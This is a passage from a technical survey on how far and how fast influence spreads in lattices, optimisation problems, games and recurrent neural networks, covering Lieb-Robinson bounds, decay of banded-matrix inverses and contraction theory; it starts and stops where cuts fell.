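Because time is continuous here, any number of interactions can act within any interval, though with rapidly falling weight, so there is no hard limit on how far a change can spread in a given time. For a chain of magnets with nearest-neighbour interactions of strength h, *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics* (2023) gives the bound (2ht)^r/r! at distance r. At ht = 1 this is 0.0003 at distance 10 and 4 × 10^−13 at distance 20. The tail falls faster than exponentially, roughly as e^(−r log r), and *Lieb-Robinson bounds with exponential-in-volume tails* (2025) notes that no bound for strictly local interactions can improve on this form. The worst-case speed may overstate the typical speed, since the Frobenius norm, which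 averages over quantum states, generally gives a slower cone.

Keeping track of which paths are possible can tighten the bound on the speed. Prémont-Schwarz and Hnybida consider systems with two kinds of interaction, of strengths h_0 and h_1, where interactions of the same kind commute. A chain of interactions has to alternate between the kinds, so the speed bound is proportional to √(h_0 h_1) and vanishes if either strength does. The chain bound above comes from counting only paths that never revisit a site. *Lieb-Robinson bounds for irreversible dynamics via adaptive Dyson expansion* (2026) extends this restriction to quantum systems that lose energy or information to their surroundings. Its bound doesn't depend on any term that acts on a single site. A bound for the line of units does have to include the self-coupling a, because a can amplify a change between hops.

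### Classical lattices

For classical particles, the *Poisson bracket* replaces the commutator. It combines the derivatives of two observables with respect to positions and momenta. In *Lieb-Robinson bounds in classical oscillating lattice systems*, Koot and van de Ven (2025) bound the bracket by the derivatives of one particle's later position and momentum with respect to another's earlier position and momentum. These derivatives are Jacobian blocks, so a classical Lieb–Robinson bound limits the same kind of influence as a power of A does.

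Raz and Sims (2009), in *Lieb-Robinson bounds for classical anharmonic lattice systems*, trace such bounds back to work by Marchioro and colleagues in 1978. For lattices of masses joined by springs, Raz and Sims prove that the Poisson bracket is at most a constant times e^(−μ(d − v|t|)), whatever the initial state or lattice size. Any μ is possible, but a larger μ requires a larger constant and a higher speed v, the same trade-off as in the lower half of the table.

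The bound still holds when an extra force acts on each mass, if that force varies smoothly and comes from a bounded potential. It doesn't cover a potential that grows as the fourth power of displacement, because the slope of the resulting force has no upper limit and the update therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Earlier work on that case, which Raz and Sims discuss, showed only that influence is small beyond distances larger than t by a power of log t. Raz and Sims left open whether influence spreads at a finite speed in such systems.

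Koot and van de Ven allow the oscillators to have unequal masses and any arrangement, as in glass or a doped metal, rather than requiring a regular lattice. Each oscillator can interact with arbitrarily many others, but the interactions must weaken quickly enough with distance for certain sums to stay finite.

### Growth inside the cone

In a chaotic lattice, the strength of each link varies as the state changes. The coupling matrix is built from each link's largest possible strength, so its cone is valid but may be wider than the real one. To find the real cone, physicists measure how fast a small disturbance grows or decays along a line d = vt. This rate is called the *velocity-dependent Lyapunov exponent*. An ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the growth rate of a small disturbance regardless of where it goes.

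*Velocity-dependent Lyapunov exponents in many-body quantum, semi-classical, and classical chaos* (Khemani, Huse and Nahum, 2018) explains the exponent by writing the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one as a sum over paths, each weighted by the local derivatives along it. The exponent is positive at velocity v if the total weight of the paths with that average velocity grows, and negative if it shrinks.

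Near the zero state of the line with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the link strengths are constant, and the exponent is the minimum of ln(0.8 + 0.4 cosh μ) − μv over μ. The table gives this exponent as a factor per step.

| Velocity (units per step) | Exponent | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.182 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.122 | 1.13 |
| 0.348 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.196 | 0.82 |
| 1 | −1.609 | 0.20 |

At velocity 1, the only remaining path moves outward at every step, and its weight is 0.2^t. The edge of the cone is the velocity at which the exponent crosses zero. At a fixed distance d, the velocity d/t falls as time passes, so the disturbance there doesn't grow at a steady rate, even though the system's instability is constant.

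The 1972 theorem already had a decay rate that increased with velocity, but Khemani and colleagues point out that many later versions kept only a single speed. They also find that strongly interacting quantum systems with only a few states per site can lack the positive exponents inside the cone, although the decay outside it remains. In such systems the commutator reaches its maximum size almost at once, so there is no period of exponential growth to measure.

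In *Error Propagation in Extended Chaotic Systems*, Torcini, Grassberger and Politi tested whether real disturbances move at the speed where the exponent is zero. They ran pairs of chaotic chains, typically with at least 1,024 sites, that initially differed only in a small region. They tracked the edge of the disturbance, the farthest site where the two runs differed. In chains built from three standard chaotic maps (logistic, cubic and tent), the edge moved at the predicted speed for every setting they tried.

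In chains of maps with jumps, however, finite changes can travel faster than small ones. One such chain mixes each site with its neighbours and then applies x → rx mod 1, and the effect appears for some values of r. With r = 1.2 and a mixing strength of 1/3, small changes in this chain follow exactly the rule with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, so their speed is again 0.348. The review *Front propagation into unstable states* classes the faster fronts as "pushed", because larger differences behind them drive them forward, while growth at the leading edge drives "pulled" fronts.

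In the map x → x + c mod 1, the push comes from the growth of finite differences. Infinitesimal differences stay unchanged, so their growth rate is zero. Two points a distance Δ apart lie on opposite sides of the jump with probability Δ, and the distance between them then becomes 1 − Δ. The average growth rate is therefore Δ ln((1 − Δ)/Δ), or 0.22 per step at Δ = 0.1. Torcini and colleagues conjecture that pushed fronts occur only when finite differences grow faster on average than infinitesimal ones. A jump makes the entries of A infinite, so the distance-weighted bound fails, but the hard limit of one site per step still holds because it does not depend on a Lipschitz constant.

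### Couplings that reach far

The distance-weighted bound also fails if direct links weaken too slowly with distance. Suppose they follow a power law, A_ij = K/(1 + d(i,j))^p. On an infinite lattice, the weighted row sum is then infinite for every μ > 0, because e^(μd) grows faster than any power of d.

A power-law weight can replace the exponential one. Let F(r) = 1/(1 + r)^p, with p greater than the lattice's dimension so that the row sums stay finite. Any two-hop route between distant points contains a hop of at least half the distance, and F(r/2) is at most 2^p F(r). It follows that

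Σ_k F(d(i,k)) F(d(k,j)) ≤ C F(d(i,j))

for some constant C. Koot and van de Ven impose this same condition on their interactions. Applying it t − 1 times gives

(A^t)_ij ≤ K^t C^(t−1) F(d(i,j)).

The bound can now grow exponentially in time while falling only as a power of distance. If KC > 1, the distance at which the bound drops below a fixed threshold grows exponentially with t, so a change may reach distance d in a time as short as a multiple of ln d.

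Such rapid spreading does occur in chaotic systems with long-range links, which carry a tiny disturbance far away almost at once. Chaos then amplifies it there. In *Disturbance Propagation in Chaotic Extended Systems with Long-Range Coupling*, Torcini and Lepri predict that the front in a chaotic chain with power-law links lies at a distance of about e^(λt/p), where λ is the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. For tent maps with p = 1.5 and λ = 0.338, the distance grows by about 25% per step. Their simulations of chains with up to 20,001 sites could not follow such a front for long, but the measured growth rates agreed with the prediction. Extrapolating them to long times gave 0.335, close to λ.

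The simplest power-law bound can still get the shape of the front wrong. Métivier, Bachelard and Kastner (2014), in *Spreading of Perturbations in Long-Range Interacting Classical Lattice Models*, simulated a ring of 4,096 rotors with p = 0.5, scaling down the couplings to keep their total strength finite. All the measured influences lay below the bounds. When they fitted the simple bound's height and timescale to the data, the squared error was 0.157. A sharper version, which keeps the distance dependence of each term in the sum, reduced the error to 0.0065, although they still had to slow its time evolution by a factor of about 11.

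Quantum lattices are more local under the same kind of coupling, because quantum evolution preserves the size of an observable and cannot amplify a tiny disturbance without limit. Tran, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *The Lieb-Robinson light cone for power-law interactions*, complete the proof of the light cones for lattices of finite-level systems. In one dimension, the time to cover distance r is at least about:

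- log r for p between 1 and 2
- r^(p−2) for p between 2 and 3
- r for p above 3

At p = 2.5, covering 100 times the distance takes at least about 10 times as long. Known methods for sending quantum information come close to these limits, so the cone can't be much narrower in general. For bosons, any number of which can occupy one site, *Lieb-Robinson Light Cones in Long-Range Bosonic Systems* (2026) leaves the best shape of the cone open over part of the range.

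A change can spread in a straight cone and still have a tail outside it that isn't exponentially small. In a one-dimensional model with p = 4, *Interplay of Soundcone and Supersonic Propagation in Lattice Models* (2015) shows correlations spreading first as a cone and then along power-law contours. Direct long-range links limit how fast the tail can fall off outside the cone, whatever the choice of μ.

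### Cancellation between paths

The coupling matrix contains only absolute values, so every path in A^t adds to the total, but in the actual Jacobian paths with opposite signs can cancel. For example, suppose that on the line with a = 0.8, each unit adds 0.2 times its left neighbour and subtracts 0.2 times its right neighbour. The coupling matrix is the same as before and allows growth of 20% per step. However, the Euclidean size of any change shrinks by at least 10% per step, because a change that moves right and then returns has its sign reversed and partly cancels the change that stayed. The cone with speed 0.348 is still valid, but no disturbance grows inside it.

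The bound also overestimates growth in the chaotic tent maps of Torcini and Lepri. The slope of each map is 2 or −2, so the row sums of A are 2 and the bound doubles at every step. The measured exponent of 0.338 means that a change typically grows by a factor of only 1.4 per step. If all the slopes were positive, the factor would be 2, so the whole gap comes from the signs. After 20 steps, the bound is about a million, while typical growth is below a thousand.

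Coupling matrices give the loosest bounds for dense neural layers. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs whose weights have random signs and equal sizes, scaled so that each row has Euclidean length 1. Its spectral norm is about 2, but the absolute values in each row add up to 31.6, so the coupling matrix gives a much worse bound on total amplification than the spectral norm does. The coupling matrix also has no distance structure, because every input is connected to every output.

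In a linear network with only positive links, the path sum is exact. *Transient Signal Propagation in Heterogeneous Networks under Various Inputs* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies such networks in continuous time, with enough damping to keep them stable. Along a single chain, link strengths multiply and component delays add. When a network also has inhibitory links, as in the paper's model of the primate cortex, competing paths can cancel a response or reverse its sign. A nonnegative matrix can still give an upper limit on the size of the response, but it cannot predict the sign.

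### A minimum time for local learning

A limit on how fast information spreads also sets a minimum time for any task that needs distant information. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) apply this to training in *SpatialPC*. Standard training sends the error at a network's output back through every layer in a separate pass. Local learning rules instead adjust each unit using only information from nearby units, which would suit brain-like hardware. Each round of communication covers a distance of at most ρ, so information about the correct answer takes at least D/ρ rounds to reach a unit at distance D from the output.

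The proof compares two possible answers that require opposite adjustments to the same parameter. With squared error, if the network outputs ŷ and the correct answer is y, replacing y with 2ŷ − y reverses every gradient. Until information about the answer reaches the unit, its memory is identical in both cases, so any local rule must make the same adjustment in both, and that adjustment is wrong in at least one of them.

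If N units fill n-dimensional space at a fixed density, only about r^n of them fit within distance r of the output, so some unit must be at a distance of order N^(1/n). The minimum time for changes in all the units to reach the output is therefore proportional to N on a chain, √N in a plane, and the cube root of N in three dimensions.

A network can perform a deep computation and still have a short delay between each unit and the output. Prada and colleagues run one path back and forth through every point of an n-dimensional grid of N units, then add links between neighbouring rows that all point forward along the path. The longest computation has N − 1 steps, but every unit is within n(N^(1/n) − 1) links of the output, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. A sparser two-dimensional design with 65,536 units has a path of 65,535 steps, and no unit is more than 258 links from the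 output.

The full gradient is a sum over all backward paths, so the first signal to arrive may still approximate it poorly. After K rounds, a unit has received contributions only from paths shorter than K. The missing part is the full gradient propagated back K more steps through the Jacobian, so how fast it shrinks depends on link strengths as well as distance.

In tests on images of handwritten digits, using a network with 256 units and 32 rounds, the partial gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the full ones, where 1 means the same direction. Accuracy after twenty epochs was 97.6%. The similarity depended on a training penalty that favours states that have nearly stopped changing by the last round. Strengthening this penalty raised the similarity from 0.35 to 0.93 while accuracy stayed the same, so on this task the network could learn from partial gradients that only roughly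 matched the direction of the full ones.

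## Influence at equilibrium and in optimal solutions

Some systems produce their output only after they settle. A recurrent network may run until its state stops changing, and an optimiser may search until no small step lowers the objective function. A change then has unlimited time to spread, so even a light cone that grows by 0.01 units per step eventually covers every component. Influence at equilibrium can therefore be local only if it weakens with distance.

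If all changes die out, the system forgets its starting state, so the changes that matter at equilibrium are lasting ones. In the line of units, let each unit receive a constant input p_i. The line settles where

x_i = tanh(a x_i + b x_(i−1) + b x_(i+1) + p_i).

The influence of unit j on unit i is now the effect of a lasting change in p_j on the settled value of x_i.

### Adding up paths of every length

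Compare the equilibria for two sets of inputs. Let δ list the absolute differences between the inputs and u the differences between the settled states. Since tanh never increases a difference, u ≤ Au + δ, where A is the coupling matrix. Substituting this inequality into its own right-hand side gives u ≤ δ + Aδ + A²u, and repeating the substitution gives

u ≤ (I + A + A² + ⋯) δ = (I − A)^(−1) δ.

The leftover term A^n u vanishes as n grows if every row of A sums to at most some α below 1. The remaining sum over powers of A is the *Neumann series*. Each A^t adds up the paths of t steps, so the series adds up paths of every length.

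If components act only on their neighbours, no path shorter than the graph distance d connects i and j. Paths of t steps contribute at most α^t, so the total is at most

α^d + α^(d+1) + ⋯ = α^d / (1 − α).

A contraction factor below 1 and neighbour-only coupling therefore force influence to decay exponentially with distance, even after unlimited time.

For the line with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, this estimate is 5 × 0.8^d, which is 0.54 at distance 10, but the exact entries of (I − A)^(−1) are much smaller. Away from the source, the entry g_d at distance d satisfies g_d = 0.4g_d + 0.2g_(d−1) + 0.2g_(d+1). The decaying solution is g_d = Cr^d with r + 1/r = 3, so r = 0.382, and the equation at the source gives C = √5. The exact entries therefore give the bound 2.24 × 0.382^d, which is about 0.00015 at distance 10. No smaller bound holds for all inputs, because a tiny input to a line at rest produces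 almost exactly this response per unit of input.

The simple estimate is 3,600 times larger at that distance because it treats all long paths as ending at the same unit. The distance-weighted bound avoids this mistake and can be made as close as desired to the true rate.

The simple estimate overstates the decay length most near the threshold. With b = 0.299, the rows sum to 0.998, and the simple estimate gives a decay length of 500 units. The true decay length is only 12 units because it grows as 1/√(1 − α). At b = 0.3, the series diverges and the decay disappears.

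### Inverses of banded matrices

The coupling matrix omits signs, so its series can diverge even when the true influence decays. For small changes in inputs added to the update, the exact influence is (I − J)^(−1), where J is the Jacobian of one step at the equilibrium. With short-range coupling on a line, I − J is *banded*, meaning that its nonzero entries all lie within some distance m of the diagonal. The inverse of a banded matrix usually has no zeros, but *Decay rates for inverses of band matrices* (Demko, Moss and Smith, 1984) bounds how fast its entries decay away from the diagonal.

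For a symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues, the rate depends on the *condition number* κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Benzi and Rinelli (2021), in *Refined decay bounds on the entries of spectral projectors*, state the bound for i ≠ j as

|(M^(−1))_ij| ≤ C q^(|i−j|/m), with q = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) and C = (1 + √κ)²/(2λ_max).

The proof approximates the inverse by a polynomial in M. If a polynomial P has degree k, then P(M) has no nonzero entries more than km places from the diagonal. Beyond that distance, each entry of M^(−1) equals the same entry of M^(−1) − P(M), so its size is at most the largest gap between 1/x and P(x) over the range of M's eigenvalues. For the best polynomial of degree k, this gap is Cq^(k+1).

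Truncating the Neumann series also gives a polynomial, but not the best one. In the line, the eigenvalues of I − A run from 0.2 to 1, so κ = 5, and the truncated series has an error of exactly 5 × 0.8^d, as found above. The best polynomial gives q = 0.382, which is the true rate, although the bound's constant C is 5.24 and the exact one is 2.24. *Decay bounds for functions of matrices with banded or Kronecker structure* (2015) extends the bound to infinite matrices with a finite condition number, so it also covers an infinite line.

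A large condition number κ means that the system resists some patterns of change much less than others, and weakly resisted patterns can extend over long distances. For large κ, the decay length is about m√κ/2, so with m = 1 it is 5 places at κ = 100 and 50 at κ = 10,000. This formula does not depend on the size of the matrix. As *Quasiseparable LU decay bounds for inverses of banded matrices* (2025) points out, a bound of this kind covers a family of ever larger matrices.

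The condition number can also give a decay rate that is far too slow. If m = 1 and all eigenvalues lie between 0.2 and 1 except for one at 1,000, then κ = 5,000 and the bound at distance 10 is 1.9. A refinement that Benzi and Rinelli describe leaves out the largest eigenvalue but counts the distance as one step shorter, which lowers the bound to 0.0017.

For matrices that are not symmetric, Demko and colleagues use M times its transpose, which has twice the bandwidth. This method covers the earlier line with a = 0.8 in which the two neighbours act with opposite signs. The Neumann bound for that line is infinite because the rows of its coupling matrix sum to 1.2, but the matrix theorem gives the exact rate, 0.618 per unit. For the symmetric line, however, the same method gives a weaker rate of 0.816 instead of 0.382.

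On other graphs, the difference between two units' matrix row numbers may not reflect how far apart they are. If we number a 100 × 100 grid row by row, units 1 and 101 are neighbours, while units 1 and 51 are fifty steps apart. Influence therefore falls and rises again along a row of the inverse. *On the decay of the inverse of matrices* (Canuto, Simoncini and Verani, 2013) notes that the classical bounds miss this pattern. The polynomial proof also works with graph distance, which doesn't depend on the numbering.

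### Optimal solutions with local constraints

The gradient of a smooth cost function is zero at its minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to an input gives the input's influence on the solution in terms of the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If each term of the cost involves only neighbours, the Hessian is banded and the same theorem applies. The line near zero is an example, because its equilibrium minimises the sum of 0.3x_i² − 0.2x_i x_(i+1) − p_i x_i.

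Constraints make this harder, because a rigid constraint can pass on a change at full strength. Shin, Anitescu and Zavala (2021), in *Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Graph-Structured Nonlinear Programs*, study problems in which every node of a graph has its own variables, cost and constraints, all involving only the node and its neighbours. They require two regularity conditions at the solution:

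- The *strong second-order sufficient condition* requires the cost, adjusted for the curvature of the constraints, to curve upwards in every direction left free by the equality constraints and by the inequalities that exert a force on the solution.
- The *linear independence constraint qualification* requires the gradients of all active constraints to be linearly independent, so that none is redundant.

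If both hold, a small change of size δ in the data at one node moves the solution at distance d by at most

Υ ρ^(d/4 − 1) δ, with ρ = (σ_max² − σ_min²)/(σ_max² + σ_min²),

up to an arbitrarily small correction to Υ and ρ. The exponent is rounded up and is never negative. Here σ_max and σ_min bound the singular values (stretching factors) of the matrix that combines the second derivatives with the gradients of the active constraints. The proof again uses a Neumann series, this time for the matrix times its transpose. The matrix links nodes up to two edges apart, so each further term reaches four edges farther.

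The two conditions can hold at every problem size while σ_min shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. Shin and colleagues show this with an energy store whose level follows s_(i+1) = s_i + b u_i, where u_i is the energy added at time i. The cost at each time is (a s_i² + u_i²)/2. If b = 0, the controller cannot affect the store, and an initial surplus of 1 lasts forever. Otherwise, over a long horizon, the optimal plan multiplies a surplus by a factor r at each step, where r + 1/r = 2 + ab². With a = b = 1, this is the equation for the line of units, and r is again 0.382. Lowering only a to 0.01 raises r to 0.905, and lowering only b to 0.01 raises it to 0.990. Fast decay therefore needs both a cost that penalises deviations and a controller with enough freedom to correct them.

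The general bound implies much slower decay than these rates. For nine time-steps with a = b = 1, Shin and colleagues calculated ρ = 0.9735, which implies a decay length of about 150 steps, whereas the true decay length is about 1. They recommend using the theorem to establish that decay occurs, not to compute its rate.

Because influence decays with distance, a large problem can be solved in overlapping pieces. The method splits the graph into blocks, extends each block by a few nodes, and solves each extended block with everything outside it fixed at the current guess. It then keeps only the values in the original blocks and repeats. In the line of units, extending long blocks by five units on each side puts the nearest guessed value six units from the original block. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by about 0.382^6, or 0.003, and three rounds reduce it to about 3 × 10^-8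 of its initial size.

### Flows through a network

Rebeschini and Tatikonda (2016), in *Locality in Network Optimization*, study how to route a flow at minimum cost when the amount entering each vertex must equal the amount leaving it. Their result requires every edge's cost to be strongly convex and allows no inequality constraints. But it covers finite changes of any size, whereas the theorem of Shin and colleagues holds only near a reference solution.

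Rebeschini and Tatikonda prove that a local change in the external supply and demand affects flows at distance d by at most a constant times λ^d/(1 − λ), where λ measures how slowly the position of a random walk on the network becomes independent of its starting point. As the network grows, λ stays below a constant less than 1 if the network is an *expander*, a sparse graph in which every group of up to half the vertices has many edges to the rest. They compare this result with Dobrushin's comparison theorem, which adds up influences between random variables in a similar way.

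Distances in an expander are short, so even exponential decay may not reduce influence much across the network. In a typical random network with three equal edges per vertex, λ is about 0.94. If such a network has a million vertices, most of them lie within 20 steps of any given one, and the bound is still above 1 at that distance.

Rebeschini and Tatikonda expect only polynomial decay on grids, and on a ring there may be no decay. Suppose a ring has n edges with equal quadratic costs, and one extra unit of flow must travel from a vertex to its neighbour. The direct edge carries 1 − 1/n of it and every other edge carries 1/n, however far away it is. Flow conservation is a local rule, but the effect spreads around the whole ring because each vertex must pass on whatever it receives.

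Where influence decays with distance, one can update a known solution after a local change by recomputing only the flows within some radius of the change. Each iteration then takes less computation, but an error remains that further computation inside the region cannot remove. A larger radius reduces this error but requires more computation.

### Distant players in a game

In a game, each player minimises a different cost. The outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can lower their cost by changing only their own plan. Because the costs differ, this equilibrium is usually not the minimum of any single function. *On the Unimportance of Distant Players in Sparse Stochastic Differential Network Games* (Cirant and Redaelli, 2026) considers players who each steer a randomly disturbed state over a period T. A player's cost depends on their own effort, their own state and their neighbours'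 states.

The theorem compares the full game with a reduced game that keeps only the players within distance r of player 0. The states of players farther away can follow any trajectories with finite mean squares. The error is the smallest mean squared gap between player 0's states in the two games that any joint construction can achieve, added up over time.

The threshold concerns the strength of the interactions. Let K measure how strongly a player's running cost curves in their own state, ℓ how strongly neighbours affect its slope, and c how strongly effort costs curve. The theorem requires

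ℓ / (K + c/(8T²)) ≤ θ*,

with the largest ℓ for any player and the smallest denominator among that player's neighbours. A similar condition, with 8T in place of 8T², applies to the cost at the final time. As T grows, the terms with c vanish and the requirement becomes a limit on ℓ/K, so the result doesn't rely on a short game.

The graph condition is that, at each distance from player 0, at most n players respond directly to any given player. This holds if no player directly affects more than n others. Under the graph condition, for any γ below 1, there is a threshold θ*, depending only on n and γ, below which the main factor in the error bound is at most γ^r.

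The bound also sums the contributions of all players at distance r, so it shrinks with distance only if the decay is faster than the growth in their number. If that number times the remaining constant is at most n^r, and γ is below 1/(2n), the bound at least halves with every step. After eight steps, it is below 1% of the largest mean squared state.

Cirant and Redaelli calculate the threshold for a ring where each player wants to be close to μ times each neighbour's state, with μ between 0 and 1. For quadratic costs, every such μ meets the threshold, however long the game lasts. This agrees with the Neumann bound, because if effort added nothing to the cost, each player would choose μ times the average of its two neighbours' states, and each row of the coupling matrix would sum to μ, which is less than 1.

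### A fixed total

A single global constraint can destroy locality completely. Suppose that n components each have a preferred value p_i but must add up to a fixed total S. Minimising the sum of (x_i − p_i)²/2 gives

x_i = p_i + (S − Σ_k p_k)/n.

The components influence one another only through the constraint. Raising p_j by 1 lowers every other component by 1/n, regardless of distance. Each effect is small when n is large, but the effects add up. If half of the preferred values rise by 1, every component in the other half falls by 0.5. In the line of units, by contrast, a change of 1 in the input of every unit more than ten places away moves a unit by at most 0.0002.

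When the quadratic version of the line is closed into a ring of n = 1,000 units, constraining the total to be fixed subtracts 5/n = 0.005 from every influence. The local part of the influence, 2.24 × 0.382^d at distance d, is smaller than this from distance 7 onwards. At distance 10, the constraint's effect is more than 30 times the local part.

The constraint links every component to every other, so no two are far apart in the coupling graph, and a bound that decays with distance is not very informative. Rewriting the problem with running totals, s_i = s_(i−1) + x_i, makes every constraint local and the graph a long line. This does not change the influence, because the rewritten problem is the energy store with b = 1 and a = 0, for which r = 1. Both regularity conditions hold for every n, but the smallest curvature in the second-order condition shrinks roughly as 10/n², so no single decay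 rate holds for all n. Penalising departures of the running total from a planned path, with a = 0.01, makes the influence decay by a factor of 0.905 per step.

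## Contraction and how recurrent networks forget

The equilibria in the previous section exist because the inputs stay fixed. A recurrent network usually receives a new input u_t at every step, so its state x_t, updated by x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t), may never settle. Two copies of the network that start in different states may still converge to each other if they receive the same inputs. If they always do so exponentially fast, the starting state has no lasting influence. Under one further condition, no single past input has a lasting influence either.

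### Forgetting the start and resisting the inputs

A recurrent network is *contracting* with rate ρ < 1 and overshoot K if, for every input sequence and every pair of starting states,

‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ K ρ^t ‖x_0 − x′_0‖.

In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) use this definition because it doesn't refer to any particular equilibrium or trajectory. The overshoot K allows a difference to grow before it shrinks. Suppose two units follow p → 0.5p + 10q and q → 0.5q. A change of 1 in q changes p by 10 after one step and by 7.5 after three steps, but by less than 0.01 after 15. In the line of units, K is 1 and ρ is 0.8, so every step shrinks the difference.

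Contraction compares runs with the same inputs, so it does not by itself limit how much a change in the inputs affects the state. The network x_(t+1) = 0.5x_t + 1000u_t halves any difference in its starting state at every step, but a change of 0.01 in one input moves the next state by 10. If u_t² replaces 1000u_t, the network contracts just as fast, but no finite constant bounds its sensitivity over all inputs. Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues (2026), in *BoBDeLaN*, therefore require both contraction and a bound on the *incremental gain* for a recurrent network that infers a robot arm's payload from noisy measurements. The incremental gain is the largest ratio of the size of the change in the output sequence to the size of the change in the input sequence, for runs with the same starting state, where size is the square root of the summed squares.

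A finite gain does not imply contraction. For example, a network that outputs its current input has a gain of 1, even if it also contains a hidden unit that doubles at every step and never affects the output.

*Incremental input-to-state stability* covers changes to both the starting state and the inputs. It requires the difference between the states of two runs to be at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the difference between the starting states and shrinks to zero over time. The second depends on the largest difference between the inputs and is zero when the inputs agree.

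### The influence of an input k steps back

A contracting network has this stronger property if its update is also Lipschitz in the input, with some constant L. Suppose two runs differ only in one input, by an amount δ. That input changes the next state by at most Lδ. From then on the two runs receive the same inputs, so after k more steps the difference is at most

K L ρ^k δ.

The influence of an input thus falls to 1% of its initial bound after ln(100)/ln(1/ρ) steps. This takes about 90 steps at ρ = 0.95, 460 at 0.99 and 4,600 at 0.999. An overshoot of 10 adds another 45 steps at ρ = 0.95. This effective reach in time holds for every input sequence.

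We can compare two sequences that differ at many steps by replacing the inputs one at a time and adding up the effects. The geometric series gives a total of at most KL/(1 − ρ) times the largest input difference, plus the fading effect of the starting states. This bound grows with ρ, so a network with a longer memory is more exposed to errors that persist. At ρ = 0.95 the factor 1/(1 − ρ) is 20, so the bound for a lasting sensor error is 20 times the bound for an equal error at a single step.

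### Echo states

In an echo state network, the recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The recurrent part can also be a physical object, the first of which was a bucket of water whose ripples responded to sound. Such a system is useful only if its state depends on the inputs and not on an arbitrary starting point. The *echo state property* is the formal version of this requirement. A system has it if, for every infinite history of inputs, exactly one history of states fits the update rule.

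Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, compare the echo state property with several related properties that researchers often treat as interchangeable. Earlier work derived all of them from contraction, which left open whether they imply one another. One of them, *fading memory*, requires the state to depend continuously on the input history, where closeness between histories is measured with little weight on the distant past. This means that small changes to inputs long ago have a negligible effect on the present state (*Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks*, 2025). If the states stay in a closed and bounded region of finite-dimensional space, the echo state property implies fading memory.

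Contraction implies the echo state property in such a region. If two state histories fit the same inputs, their current difference is at most Kρ^n times the width of the region for every n, so it is zero. The region has to be bounded, because the rule x → 0.5x on the whole number line allows infinitely many histories, each doubling in size with every step back in time.

The converse is false, because a network can have the echo state property and still lack the horizon calculated above. For example, the rule x → x/(1 + x) on the interval from 0 to 1 has the echo state property, since its only possible infinite history is the one in which x is always zero. But a run that starts at 1 reaches 1/(t + 1) after t steps, which approaches zero too slowly for any exponential bound.

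### Stable at every step, unstable over time

If the update is the same linear map at every step, the network contracts exactly when all the map's eigenvalues are below 1 in size. In a recurrent network, the inputs and the state change the Jacobian from one step to the next, and checking each Jacobian's eigenvalues is no longer enough. Take two matrices:

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

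All the eigenvalues of A and B are zero, and applying either matrix twice erases any state. But A moves the second coordinate into the first and doubles it, while B moves the first into the second and doubles it. Their product AB is [[4, 0], [0, 0]], so when the two matrices alternate, starting with B, a change in the first coordinate grows fourfold every two steps and is about a million times larger after 20. If the input selects the matrix, the network forgets any earlier state within two steps under a constant input but is unstable under an alternating one.

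This can't happen if every matrix in the set shrinks changes as measured by the same norm, because the shrinking factors then multiply. Such a norm exists for A alone. If the second coordinate counts four times as much as the first, A halves the size of any change it doesn't erase. But in the same norm, B multiplies the size of a change in the first coordinate by 8. No single norm works for both matrices, because their product grows.

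Reducing the 2 in B to 0.4 makes a common norm possible. If the second coordinate counts √5 times as much as the first, each matrix shrinks every change to at most √0.8, or about 0.894, of its size, so the network contracts at that rate. The Euclidean norm doesn't work because A doubles some changes when they are measured in it. Converting back to the Euclidean norm gives an overshoot of √5.

A computer can search for such a norm. Let ‖x‖_P² = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Neither ρ²P − AᵀPA nor ρ²P − BᵀPB may have a negative eigenvalue. For a given ρ, these *linear matrix inequalities* define a convex problem. In the example, P has 1 and 5 on its diagonal.

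### Sharp conditions for networks with activations

A network with the update x → Ψ(Wx + Bu), where Ψ applies an activation function to each unit, has infinitely many possible Jacobians, because each unit's slope can vary. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, cover all of them with one matrix inequality. Let two states differ by d, let v = Wd, and let the next states differ by h. For slopes between 0 and 1, LipSDP's inequality h_i(v_i − h_i) ≥ 0 holds for each unit. It is enough to find P and nonnegative weights q_i such that, for all d and h,

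ρ²‖d‖_P² − ‖h‖_P² ≥ 2 Σ_i q_i h_i(v_i − h_i).

The right-hand side cannot be negative for any real pair of states, so ‖h‖_P ≤ ρ‖d‖_P.

Many earlier conditions for contraction allowed activation slopes from −1 to 1, although the slopes of ReLU and tanh lie between 0 and 1. Gokhale and colleagues show that using this narrower range admits more weight matrices, and that continuous-time networks admit more still. For a single unit with weight w, the update x → tanh(wx + u) contracts only if |w| < 1. The continuous-time network dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx + u) contracts for every w below 1, including −5, because negative feedback can only speed up convergence.

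The conflict between norms reappears in continuous time. Suppose two units have cross-weights of 4 and −4. When both activations are at full slope, the linear system is stable, with eigenvalues −1 ± 4i. When one activation is at full slope and the other is flat, P must weight one coordinate at least four times as heavily as the other for the system to contract. Swapping the two activations' roles reverses the required weighting, so no single P works in both cases.

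Gokhale and colleagues also give a formula that produces every weight matrix allowed by their continuous-time condition. They used it to build image classifiers that output the equilibrium of a contracting network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their model reached 78.3% accuracy with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0% for an earlier equilibrium model with 172,000. Their model computes its recurrent weights from the input image, which makes it more flexible. The network is still guaranteed to contract for each image, but its sensitivity to changes in the image no longer has a single global bound.

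Connecting contracting networks can destroy contraction, because feedback between them may amplify changes. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* proves sufficient conditions for identical contracting networks to remain contracting when joined over an undirected graph.

### Contraction by construction

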